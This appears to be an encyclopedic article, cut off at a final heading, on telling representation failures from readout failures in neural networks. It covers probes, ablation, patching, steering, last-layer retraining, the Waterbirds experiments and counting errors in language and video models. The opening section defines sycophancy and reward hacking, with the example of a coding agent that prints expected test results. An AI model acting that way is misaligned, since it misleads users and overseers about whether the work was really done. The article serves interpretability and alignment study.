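# Representation failures and readout failures in AI alignment

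## What the distinction says and how it is tested

Representation failure and readout failure are two explanations for a wrong output from a neural network. In a representation failure, the network's internal states lack the information needed for the right output, or hold it only in a form that the rest of the network cannot use. In a readout failure, the states hold the information in usable form, but the output does not follow it or follows it in the wrong direction. The two failures call for different remedies, as Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) pointed out in *RepProbe*, their study of video models that miscount repeated exercise movements.

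The distinction applies to several problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Hallucination is a fluent, confident statement by a language model that is false or has no basis. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy, as when a chatbot drops a correct answer because the user objects. Reward hacking is getting a high training or test score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a coding agent might look up the expected test results and write a program that just prints them. Goal misgeneralization is when a system in new situations competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

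Outputs alone do not show which explanation holds. A chatbot that gives in to a mistaken user may have computed the right answer and then overridden it, or it may never have computed it. A low training error does not distinguish these cases either. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attributes sycophancy and reward hacking to underspecification, meaning that training adjusts a network to lower its error and does not favor either of two internal features that lower it equally well.

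### How a network produces an output

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. An image classifier, for example, starts from pixel values and ends with one score per category. The list that a network computes at one layer and position for a given input is called an activation.

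Software splits a language model's prompt into tokens (words or parts of words). *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes how the model then processes them. In each of several dozen layers, the model computes an activation for every position in the token sequence. A mechanism called attention lets the activation at one position draw on those at earlier positions but not later ones. To produce the answer, an output layer turns the final layer's activation at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. So if a prompt presents a text and then a question about it, information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text.

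### The two definitions

A network can be split at any one layer into an encoder and a readout. The encoder f is everything up to the split, and it turns an input x into an activation z = f(x). The readout s is everything after the split, and it turns z into the output s(z). Fel and colleagues divide models this way, as Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did earlier in *Amnesic Probing*, when studying the language model BERT.

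Let y be the variable that the right output depends on, such as whether a statement is true. A reader is any function that takes in z and returns a guess at y. The class of readers needs fixing in advance; it might contain only linear ones, which multiply each number in z by a weight and add up the results. Then:

- The network has a representation failure for y if no reader in the class recovers y from z.
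- The network has a readout failure for y if some reader in the class recovers y from z, but s(z) does not track y.

Both definitions concern many inputs. A reader can be right about a single input by luck, so classifying one wrong answer requires testing others like it. Both definitions also allow for degrees. In Khoshnoodi and Bargal's study, Cosmos-Reason2-8B's counts of repetitions in real videos were off by 3.91 on average, while a linear reader of the same activations was off by 2.49. A better readout could remove the difference. The remaining error may occur because the activations do not hold the information in linear form, or because the reader had too few examples to learn from.

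Whether an error counts as a representation failure or a readout failure depends on the variable, layer, position and class of readers being considered. The variable matters because a network may represent a user's opinion perfectly without representing the evidence on the question at all. The layer matters because information can disappear in later layers. If a reader recovers y at layer 10 but no reader in the class recovers it at layer 30, the same wrong answer is a readout failure when judged at layer 10 and a representation failure when judged at layer 30, and the fault lies in the layers between. Position matters because information may be available at earlier positions in a text but never reach the last position, where the answer forms.

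Whether a failure counts as a representation failure or a readout failure can also depend on the class of readers. Suppose z has two coordinates, each +1 or −1, and y is their product. No linear reader gets all four combinations right, but a quadratic reader, which can multiply coordinates, recovers y exactly. Fel and colleagues similarly found that, in image models, two methods of removing a concept from the activations could leave information that a quadratic reader recovered.

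The class of readers should match what the readout can do. At the final layer of a language model, the readout is a normalization step followed by a linear map. Khoshnoodi and Bargal therefore used a linear reader there, since anything it recovers is in a form the output layer can take in. At an earlier cut, the readout includes many layers and can use more complicated codes, so a linear reader may miss information that the model could use. Getting a model to report what its activations already hold is a separate research problem, called eliciting latent knowledge.

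### Why "absent" has to mean "not usable"

A stricter definition would count information as absent only if no reader of any kind could recover it. That definition would yield almost no representation failures. Information theory measures the link between two variables by their mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y for an observer with unlimited computing power. The data processing inequality states that for any function t,

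I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Processing an input cannot add information about it, so the raw input holds at least as much information as any layer. For example, the pixels of a photograph contain all the information about the bird in it that any activation does. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a layer loses no information, a flexible enough reader with enough training data can learn any task from it.

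Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, repaired the concept by limiting the observer. Their example is a set of encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense the messages hold a great deal of information about an opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would break the code. To a reader who cannot break it, they are worth close to nothing. Xu and colleagues fix a family V of predictors. The quantity H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true value) that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without X. Usable information is the improvement:

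I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's measure. If V is limited, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Decrypting a message creates it, as does a good encoder that turns pixels into features from which a simple reader can pick out the bird. A representation failure means that z holds too little usable information about y for the stated family of readers. Xu and colleagues also proved bounds on the error of estimating usable information from a sample, whereas Shannon's measure is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers.

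Some information comes from the weights rather than the input. Whether a text contains a spelling mistake is a property of the input, but a question about a poet's birthplace does not contain the answer, so the network has to supply it from its weights. The activations can lack such a fact because training never stored it or because the network did not retrieve it for this prompt. The definitions above apply to the activations, so both cases count as representation failures at the layer in question, although they may need different repairs.

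### A toy example

Suppose a model must choose between answers A and B after a user voices an opinion. Its activation has two coordinates. The first holds the evidence (+1 for A, −1 for B), and the second holds the user's view on the same scale. The readout multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results. If the total is positive, the model answers A.

Let the evidence favour A and the user favour B, so that z = (+1, −1). With weights (0.4, 1.0) the total is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, and the model wrongly answers B. With weights (1.0, 0.4) it is 1.0 − 0.4 = +0.6, and the model answers A. The activation is the same in both calculations, so the wrong answer was a readout failure.

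Now suppose the encoder never computes the evidence, so the first coordinate is always 0. The weight on that coordinate has no effect, and the output depends only on the user's view. A negative weight on the user's view would make the model contradict every user, which helps only when the user is wrong. This is a representation failure, and no reweighting can make the output depend on the evidence.

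The table includes two more changes. One is a simple form of steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. Here it adds 3 to the evidence coordinate. The other change multiplies that coordinate by 3. The user is wrong in every column.

| | Evidence held, A is right | Evidence held, B is right | Evidence missing, A is right | Evidence missing, B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
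| Activation z | (+1, −1) | (−1, +1) | (0, −1) | (0, +1) |
| Weights (0.4, 1.0) | −0.6, wrong | +0.6, wrong | −1.0, wrong | +1.0, wrong |
| Weights (1.0, 0.4) | +0.6, right | −0.6, right | −0.4, wrong | +0.4, wrong |
| Weights (0.4, 1.0), evidence plus 3 | +0.6, right | +1.8, wrong | +0.2, right | +2.2, wrong |
| Weights (0.4, 1.0), evidence times 3 | +0.2, right | −0.2, right | −1.0, wrong | +1.0, wrong |

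Adding a constant to the coordinate pushes every answer toward A, whether or not the model represents the evidence. A researcher who tested this only on questions where A is right would think it had repaired both models. Multiplying the coordinate repairs only the model that already represents the evidence there.

### Where the distinction comes from

Psychologists made a similar distinction long before language models existed. Egon Brunswik's lens model describes how people use cues, such as today's temperature, to judge things they cannot observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather. Each cue has a validity, which is how strongly it relates to the thing judged, and a utilization, which is how strongly it relates to the judgment. Poor judgments can come from poor cues or from good cues that the judge weights badly. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces the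 idea to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider. In a 1955 study, Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the measured IQs was 0.47.

A formula, the lens model equation, splits such a correlation into parts:

r = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²).

R_e is how well a linear combination of the cues predicts the truth, and R_s is how well such a combination predicts the judgments. G is the match between the two sets of predictions, and C is the agreement between truth and judgments that the linear models leave out. A low R_e suggests that the cues are weak, at least as linear predictors, while a low or negative G suggests that the judge weights them badly. Researchers have to infer a human judge's use of cues from the judgments, but they can record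 a language model's internal states between the cues and the judgment. Laubrock therefore places two lenses in series. In the first, the model encodes the cues of a text in its activations, and in the second, it reads the activations out into an answer.

In neuroscience, *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar distinction between sensory coding, the mapping from a stimulus to neural activity, and information readout, the mapping from neural activity to a choice. For example, the precise timing of a neuron's spikes may carry information about a stimulus, but if the downstream circuit responds only to their rate, that information doesn't affect behaviour. Only information about the stimulus that also informs the choice helps an animal do its task. *MINT*, a software toolbox for analysing neural recordings, computes this quantity,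 called intersection information. Panzeri and colleagues also noted that a feature of neural activity can carry information about both the stimulus and the choice and still contribute nothing to performance. They concluded that recordings can suggest hypotheses, but testing them requires manipulating the activity directly. The same holds for artificial networks, where manipulation is much easier.

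### Kinds of evidence, from weak to strong

The easiest test is to ask the question in a different way. A researcher can reword it, reverse the order of the answer options, or use the probability the model assigns to each option instead of the text it writes. Laubrock used the probabilities and averaged them over both orders, because a model's choice often depended on the order. If one wording yields the right answer, the model can derive that answer from the input. This does not show whether the original failure was one of representation or readout, since a new prompt changes both the activations and how the model uses them. If every wording fails, the activations may still contain the information.

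A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains directly on activations to recover a given variable. In the terms above, it is a reader fitted to labelled examples. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings. One worry is that a probe may learn the task itself, with little contribution from the model.

Hewitt and Liang devised the control task to check for this. Their real task was to recover each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorizing them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3%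 and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorizing. Shrinking that layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with nearly the same accuracy on the real task.

Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict whether inserting a given state from a model's step-by-step reasoning leads to the right answer. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat it, by a mean AUROC margin of 0.284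 in one model and 0.263 in another. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

Low selectivity on a random-tag control is a reason for caution, but it does not prove that the information is missing from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that poses the task to the model as a prompt. The probe scored 74.48% on the control, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the other tests in the same paper pointed the opposite way. The control relies on the assumption that activations cannot encode the random task, so only the probe could have learned it. But activations do encode which word is present, and each word's random tag depends only on the word.

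Other controls test simpler explanations for a probe's accuracy. Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how well it scores when there is nothing to learn. With held-out groups, all material from one source, such as an article or a video, goes into either the training set or the test set, so the probe cannot benefit from recognizing the source. A classifier trained on the raw text shows how well surface cues predict the variable. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may be detecting only surface cues that survive in the activations, and whether this counts as representing the variable is debatable. Khoshnoodi and Bargal combined several such controls. Their probe for Cosmos-Reason2-8B was off by 2.49 repetitions on videos from unseen sources, compared with 6.57 after they shuffled the labels, which is no better than guessing. Longer clips tend to contain more repetitions, so they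 also predicted the count from duration alone. The error relative to the true count was 0.57 for that predictor and 0.30 for the probe.

Even a well-controlled probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained some models on tasks that required a grammatical property, such as tense or the number of the subject, and others on tasks that did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. This does not count against a claim of readout failure, which is that the model's output does not follow the information it contains. It does matter when someone uses a probe to explain a correct answer.

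Ablation tests whether a model uses information by removing it. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect a property in BERT's activations, deleted the direction the probe found, and repeated this until no linear probe beat guessing. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. Deleting fine-grained part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it to 56.5%. A probe detected the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer, yet deleting this information left word prediction at 94.2%, marginally better than before. In BERT's usual training setting, which hides the word to be predicted, the same deletion lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points, so whether a model uses information can depend on the task.

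Ablation also has limits. Deleting linear information can leave nonlinear traces and can remove correlated properties. Ablation also measures reliance, meaning how much the output changes when one property changes, and a readout may rely on a property too weakly. In the toy example, deleting the evidence moves the total from −0.6 to −1.0, so the readout did use the evidence but gave it too little weight.

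Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another, which can use a different input or a different version of the model. Laubrock swapped activations between base models, which are trained only to predict text, and their post-trained versions, which are trained further to act as assistants. If swapping the activations at a text's positions transfers a change in the answers, the two versions encode the text differently. If the change transfers only when the activations after the text are swapped, the versions differ in how they use the text. Patching can therefore localize a fault in a way that a probe cannot. But a hybrid of two models can perform better or worse than both, and changing part of an activation can affect the output through an unintended pathway.

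Steering comes closer to a repair, since it needs no donor run. A common choice of direction is the difference between the average activations of two classes, such as true and false statements. To rule out that any push of the same size would work, Laubrock compared such directions with 50 random ones and with 50 differences between random halves of the texts. A response shows that the readout is sensitive to the direction, but not that the model held the right information about each input, because a fixed push can supply an answer the model never computed, as in the table above. Steering is strong evidence only if it corrects errors on both classes and leaves correct answers unchanged.

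The strongest evidence comes from light retraining with the encoder held fixed. A researcher freezes f, retrains s or its last layer on a modest number of labelled examples, and tests it on new inputs. If the answers become right, the frozen activations held what the task needed. In the toy example, this means changing the weights from (0.4, 1.0) to (1.0, 0.4). Retraining the whole network is harder to interpret because the encoder may also change. Laubrock, who added about 2,000 labelled judgments to 20,000 ordinary training conversations, therefore checked whether probes fitted before the training still worked after it. A retrained readout is also a kind of probe and needs the same controls, because it can rely on a spurious feature, which accompanies the right answer in the training examples but doesn't determine it.

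This ranking is rough. A careful patching experiment can provide stronger evidence than a crude steering experiment, and a case is most convincing when different kinds of evidence agree.

### Which remedy should fit which failure

If the distinction is sound, it should predict which repairs work. Steering and reweighting should do little to fix a representation failure, because the activations contain nothing to amplify. The repair has to add the missing variable to the activations, through training data that require the network to compute it, an objective that rewards computing it, or an input that supplies it. Smaller changes should fix a readout failure, such as steering, retraining the last layer, training on a small set of well-chosen examples, or penalizing reliance on the wrong property.

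More data of the same kind should help with neither failure. Suppose the user is right in every training example of the toy model. The two coordinates then always agree, so weights of (0.4, 1.0) and (1.0, 0.4) produce identical totals of +1.4 or −1.4. The user's view is also enough to get the right answer, so the encoder need not compute the evidence. Training can favour one set of weights over the other, or push the encoder to compute the evidence, only if the user is wrong in some examples.

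Extensive retraining changes both the encoder and the readout and might repair either failure, so its success does not show which one was present. Unsuccessful steering does not establish a representation failure, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong direction, layer or strength. Two results would count against the distinction. The first is that well-controlled probes clearly detect a variable at the final layer, but no retraining of the readout corrects the answers. The second is that steering corrects errors of both kinds in a model even though no reasonable method can detect any trace of the variable in its activations.

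## An image classifier that judges birds by their background

Waterbirds is a test for image classifiers that Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019. The classifier has to tell land birds from water birds in images that combine pictures of birds from one collection with landscapes from another. In 95% of the training images the background matches the bird, with land birds on land and water birds on water, so the background is a spurious feature. The two groups with matching backgrounds contain 3,498 and 1,057 training images, while the two mismatched groups contain only 184 and 56.

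A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of images like these and wrong on every mismatched one. Researchers therefore report a classifier's worst-group accuracy, its accuracy on the group where it does worst, which would be 0% for this classifier.

### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) started with ResNet-50, a standard image network that had already learned to classify everyday objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They then trained it on Waterbirds in the usual way, by minimizing its average error. Its mean accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, was 98.1%, but its worst-group accuracy was 74.9%.

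They also tested networks on images of birds against plain gray to find out whether the networks had any information about the birds themselves. One network scored 73.8% in its worst group on ordinary test images and 93.7% on gray ones. Another, which had seen no mismatched images in training, scored 38.4% and 94%. These networks could recognize the birds when no background interfered. But like rewording a prompt, this test alone cannot distinguish a representation failure from a readout failure.

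Retraining the last layer can fix this. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the network's last layer with a new one, fitted on about 500 held-out images with equal numbers from each group, and kept the other layers fixed. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Group DRO reached 91.4%, but it trains the whole network, with extra weight on the worst group, and needs group labels for all the training images. Retraining the last layer also lowered mean accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%, since the background is a useful cue when it matches the bird in most images.

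This is strong evidence of a readout failure, because the encoder stayed fixed and the old and new layers are both linear. The background also could not help the new layer, since it matched the bird in only half of the balanced images.

Still, 500 labeled images might teach a new layer to recognize birds from almost any activations. Applying the same procedure to other encoders tests this.

| Training of the encoder | Worst-group accuracy before | After retraining the last layer |
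|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds without mismatched images | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| ImageNet only | no bird classifier yet | 88.7% |
| Waterbirds only | 6.9% | 53.9% |

When the encoder had been trained only on Waterbirds images, the new layer reached 53.9%, so the balanced images are not enough by themselves. That network's failure was largely one of representation, even though its outputs went wrong in the same way as the others'. The information about birds came mostly from ImageNet training, which supplied enough for 88.7% (third row), while training on Waterbirds added about four points. The Waterbirds results therefore support the claim that the information was present more strongly than the claim that ordinary training on biased images produces it. Ordinary training can produce it with more data. On CelebA, a larger set of celebrity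 photographs in which hair color correlates with gender, retraining the last layer of a network without ImageNet training raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%.

These networks also have no fixed preference for backgrounds. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network to classify the background instead of the bird, the bird became the misleading cue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds.

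The last layer seems to add the two cues together. On Waterbirds, the score for a full image was close to the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) examined how retraining changes such a sum, using small networks trained on strings of bits. Each string contained a core feature, which determines the label, and a simpler spurious feature. The networks learned to compute the two features in separate groups of neurons. Retraining the last layer helped mainly by shrinking the weights on the group that computed the spurious feature, much as the toy example in the previous section improved when the weight on the user's opinion fell.

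### When the network does not learn the bird

Last-layer retraining fails if the core feature never reaches the last layer. Qiu and colleagues found that networks learn the core feature more slowly when the spurious one is simpler or matches the label more often. With limited data, this delay led to worse final performance.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested an extreme case using images of a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. The task was to classify the vehicle, but in training each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle. The network, which was trained from scratch, scored 0% in its worst group. Retraining its last layer raised that score only to about the 61.4% reached by retraining the last layer of a network trained on the digits alone. When the pairing held in 99% of training images, retraining the last layer came close to the accuracy of a network trained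 on the vehicles alone.

Noise can have a similar effect. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analyzed a two-layer linear network in which the first layer computes features and the second reads them out. In bird terms, the label equals the bird feature plus noise of variance η_bird². During training, the background feature equals the label plus noise of variance η_bg². At test time it is only noise. The combination that minimizes the training error gives the bird a share of

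α = η_bg² / (η_bird² + η_bg²)

and the background the remaining 1 − α. The noisier the bird feature, the less the network uses it.

In the paper's simplest illustration, the network has a single feature, which combines bird and background in one number. If the bird's noise variance is four times the background's, then α = 0.2 and the feature is 0.2 × bird + 0.8 × background. A new last layer can only rescale this feature. Multiplying by 5 restores the bird to full weight but gives the background a weight of 4, which adds a great deal of noise at test time. If the background's noise variance is instead four times the bird's, then α = 0.8, and multiplying by 1.25 restores the bird to full weight while giving the background a weight of only 0.25.

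For wider networks, Ye and colleagues proved bounds on the error after retraining. If the bird is less noisy than the background, this error is, in the limit, at most (1 + η_bird²/η_bg²) times the lowest possible error. If the bird is much noisier, the error can stay far above that minimum, however well the last layer fits. Ordinary Waterbirds is a favorable case, because the bird always determines the label and the background disagrees with the label in 5% of training images.

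They then flipped up to 10% of the bird labels while keeping the background's disagreement at 5%. Accuracy after last-layer retraining fell from 95.0% to 87.6%. (These figures are for the worse of two groups, one per background, so they are not comparable with those above.) The images for retraining also had flipped labels, but these don't explain the whole drop, because a last layer fitted with the same noisy labels to features from the original ImageNet network reached 93.1%. Training on the noisy Waterbirds images had therefore removed usable information about the birds that the network started with.

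This was a partial representation failure, and the remedy that worked changed the encoder. Freeze then Train keeps some of the pretrained network's features fixed and trains the rest. With 10% of labels flipped, it reached 92.4% after the same last-layer retraining.

### A penalty for relying on the background

Retraining on balanced data requires labeled images in which the bird and background don't match. Fel and colleagues studied a version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in all 2,066 training images. A rule about backgrounds therefore fits the labels as well as a rule about birds. This kind of ambiguity can also lead to goal misgeneralization.

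They resolved the ambiguity by specifying a direction in activation space. They put 64 birds on both backgrounds, subtracted the activation for each land version from that for the water version, and averaged the differences. Scaled to length 1, the result is the background direction v. Computing it takes no labels for the birds, though someone does have to know that the background is the problem. Training then minimizes

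L = R + λE[ν²],

where R is the ordinary training error, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and E is the average over images. The quantity ν measures how sensitive the readout's score s(z) is to a change along v. In the simplest version it is the slope of the score in that direction, ν = ∇s(z)·v.

For a linear readout, s(z) = w·z + b, the gradient ∇s(z) is w for every image, so ν = w·v and the penalty is λ(w·v)². The penalty is zero exactly when the weights are orthogonal to the background direction (w·v = 0). A background change that moves the activation by c·v then changes the score by c(w·v) = 0. Fel and colleagues also tried other measures of ν, such as the change in score after swapping an image's background coordinate for another image's. They proved that with a linear readout and fixed activations, the penalty based on each measure is a positive constant times (w·v)², so it is zero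 under the same condition.

A two-coordinate example shows how the penalty selects among weights with equal training error. Let z = (bird, background), so that v = (0, 1), and let both coordinates equal the label y, which is +1 or −1, in every training image. With weights (w₁, w₂) and b = 0, the score is (w₁ + w₂)y, and the squared error is (1 − w₁ − w₂)². The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.6) all give zero error. Adding the penalty λw₂² makes (1, 0) the only minimum for any positive λ.

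The experiments used DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, as the encoder. With the encoder frozen and a linear readout, every version of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy above 95% and a probe detected the background as well as before, so the original fault was in the readout.

The choice of direction mattered more than the choice of penalty. In one comparison with a frozen encoder, penalizing the averaged difference gave about 90% worst-group accuracy, while penalizing a trained probe's direction gave about 80%. A probe's direction is the one that best separates the two backgrounds. It can differ from the direction in which the activations move when the background changes, because other properties of the image also vary along that direction. When it does, a readout penalized for using the probe's direction can still partly use the background.

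### The same shortcut in chest X-rays

Fel and colleagues repeated the experiment on the task of detecting a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A classifier that learns to detect the drain will do well on treated patients and miss untreated ones, who most need the diagnosis. The training set had 576 X-rays with both a collapsed lung and a drain, and 576 with neither.

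The experiment used a linear readout on a frozen encoder for medical images. The readout reached 33.3% worst-group accuracy with ordinary training, and 56.0% when trained on equal numbers of examples from all four combinations of lung and drain. Penalizing a drain direction derived from 600 annotated X-rays closed most of that gap.

The encoder was the same in both cases, so the difference between 33.3% and 56.0% was a readout failure. The remaining errors need another explanation, because 56.0% is little better than a coin toss. Each group in the test set also had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

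The researchers also tried to find the shortcut without drain annotations. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, each active on only a few inputs. A language model then rated how likely each of 120 candidate features was to be a misleading cue, based on where the feature was active. It flagged drains, but also electrode leads, printed text and image borders. Penalizing multiple directions built from these ratings matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced data in several cases.

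### How a penalty on the readout changes the encoder

Fel and colleagues also trained all of DINOv2 on the 2,066 bird images. Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% without the penalty and between 93% and 97.7% with it, depending on the version. But in this setting, the network can lower the penalty without the readout learning to ignore the background.

One way is for the encoder to learn to represent the background along a different direction. If v stays fixed at its starting value, the penalty does not apply to the new direction, and the readout can use the background again. The background still predicts every training label, so training pushes the encoder to do this as long as some training error remains. The researchers therefore recomputed v from the paired images every 100 training steps. In a separate test with updates every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95%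 after the first update and stayed there. With much longer gaps, the readout's reliance on the background increased again between updates.

The encoder can also stop representing the background. One version of the penalty uses the slope multiplied by the activation's own coordinate along v:

ν = (∇s(z)·v)(z·v).

This product is zero if the readout ignores the direction or if the encoder makes z·v zero. With this version, the average activations for land and water backgrounds merged within each class of bird, and even a newly trained nonlinear probe failed to detect the background. Blocking the training signal that reached the encoder through z·v kept the background readable and changed only the readout.

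Methods that directly delete background information from a network's activations can leave it in a nonlinear form. LEACE, for example, removes the difference between the average activations for the two backgrounds. When the researchers applied it at a middle layer during training, a new linear probe there had an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, the network had converted the information back into a form that linear probes could detect.

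Because a trainable encoder can change in these ways, the frozen-encoder result is better evidence of a readout failure. The changes also affect monitoring. At the last layer, the simple slope penalty kept the AUROC of the original background probe near 1.0, while the penalties that gave the highest accuracy brought it close to chance. A bird classifier doesn't need to represent the background, but developers who use the same penalty against sycophancy in a language model may still want a probe that detects it.

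## Models that miscount words and models trained to answer wrongly

Some language models miscount how many times a word is repeated in a short list. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times, separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 correctly answered 10. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights. Each model gave the same answer in all ten runs because the experiment always took the most probable next token.

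The errors depend on the form of the list. Llama-3B counted correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words. None of these separators helped Llama-1B, but it correctly answered 10 for a list of ten "1"s or ten "0"s.

### What the probe recovered

Venkatesh trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the count from the activation at the last position of the prompt, and scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. In Llama-1B, R² was above 0.99 from the first layer onward. In Llama-3B, it was similarly high through the middle layers and 0.93 at the last layer. Venkatesh concluded that the models represent the count correctly but fail to pass it on to the output.

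The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the R². The probe data consisted of 13 prompts, one for each list length from 3 to 15. Every extra "apple" makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe that detected only prompt length would score just as well. Testing the probe on each prompt after training it on the other 12 does not rule this out, because count and prompt length increase together across all 13.

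Prompts in which the two differ would distinguish these explanations. One of the study's lists has nine apples and a banana. When spaces separated the words, all five models miscounted the apples, and Qwen2.5-3B answered 10, the length of the list. The probe data did not include lists of this kind.

For a list of only apples, the length is enough to work out the right answer. The probe result therefore supports a readout failure if the variable is list length, but it does not show that the models represent the number of apples as such.

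### Reading each layer with the model's own output map

The logit lens, which the writer Nostalgebraist described in 2020, shows what a model would output if it stopped at an earlier layer. It applies the model's own final normalization and output map to the activation at that layer. Unlike a probe, which learns a new map for the variable of interest, the lens detects only information already in the form the output layer uses.

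Each layer of these models has an attention step followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each position separately and adds its result to the activation. In Llama-1B, the lens's top number was 12 going into layer 14 of 16, still 12 after the attention step, and 8 after the MLP. The right answer, 10, remained among the five most probable tokens. In all three models that miscounted the apples, the block that produced the final wrong answer was about 85% to 93% of the way through the model.

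In Llama-1B, the lens gave 12 going into this block for every list length tested between 7 and 15, so the number the block replaced was usually already wrong. This does not quite fit Venkatesh's description of the block as overwriting a correct count. The block also did not erase the information the probe was using, since R² at that layer was 0.997.

### Removing the block

To test whether the block causes the error, Venkatesh ablated it by setting its contribution to zero. In Llama-3B, Venkatesh also ran a second version of the test, replacing the contribution with the block's average output on lists of distinct words.

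| Apples in the list | Llama-1B, normal | Llama-1B, block set to zero | Llama-3B, block set to zero | Llama-3B, block set to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In Llama-1B the block contributes to the error, but ablating it never restored the right count. The ablation changed the answer from 8 to 16 for the longer lists, and it made a right answer wrong for the list of eight.

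In the last column, three of the six answers are right and the other three are off by one. The average that replaced the block's output does not depend on the length of the list, so the differences between the answers must come from elsewhere in the model. This is better evidence of a readout failure than the probe, although it rests on six prompts. The question remains open for Llama-1B. Retraining its output layer on lists like these, with everything before it frozen, would be a more direct test.

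### Counting repetitions in videos

Khoshnoodi and Bargal have stronger evidence from video models. Their benchmark contains 32,233 clips cut from exercise videos and 10,000 synthetic clips, each with 1 to 20 complete repetitions. On exercise clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, the best of seven general-purpose models, Cosmos-Reason2-8B, came within one of the true count 22.2% of the time. A program built for counting repetitions came that close 65.6% of the time.

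They trained a linear probe on the final layer's activations for 1,000 clips and tested it on clips from other source videos. Since the output layer is linear too, they argue that the probe has no more capacity than the model's own readout. On exercise clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, the model's answers were off by 6.35 on average and the probe's by 2.75. For a second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the average errors were 13.43 for the model and 3.54 for the probe.

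The argument about capacity is sound. The probe is in effect a retrained last layer, like the new layers fitted to the bird classifiers, so the result is good evidence of a readout failure. But the output layer has a harder task than the probe, even with equal capacity. The probe was trained on labeled counts and only has to choose among 20 numbers, while the output layer must use one set of weights for every task. Changing those weights to improve counting might make other answers worse.

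The synthetic clips are weaker evidence that the models count internally than the probes' accuracy suggests. The probes came within one of the true count on more than 91% of the clips, compared with less than 18% for the models' answers, and they could not have used duration as a cue because every clip lasts four seconds. However, the models received only 16 frames per clip, too few to show each repetition separately when there are more than 16. A probe trained on labeled examples can still learn which pattern of frames goes with which count, even if nothing in the model has counted. This is less of a problem for the exercise clips, since Cosmos-Reason2-8B received a median of 57 frames for each.

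### When nobody can check the answer

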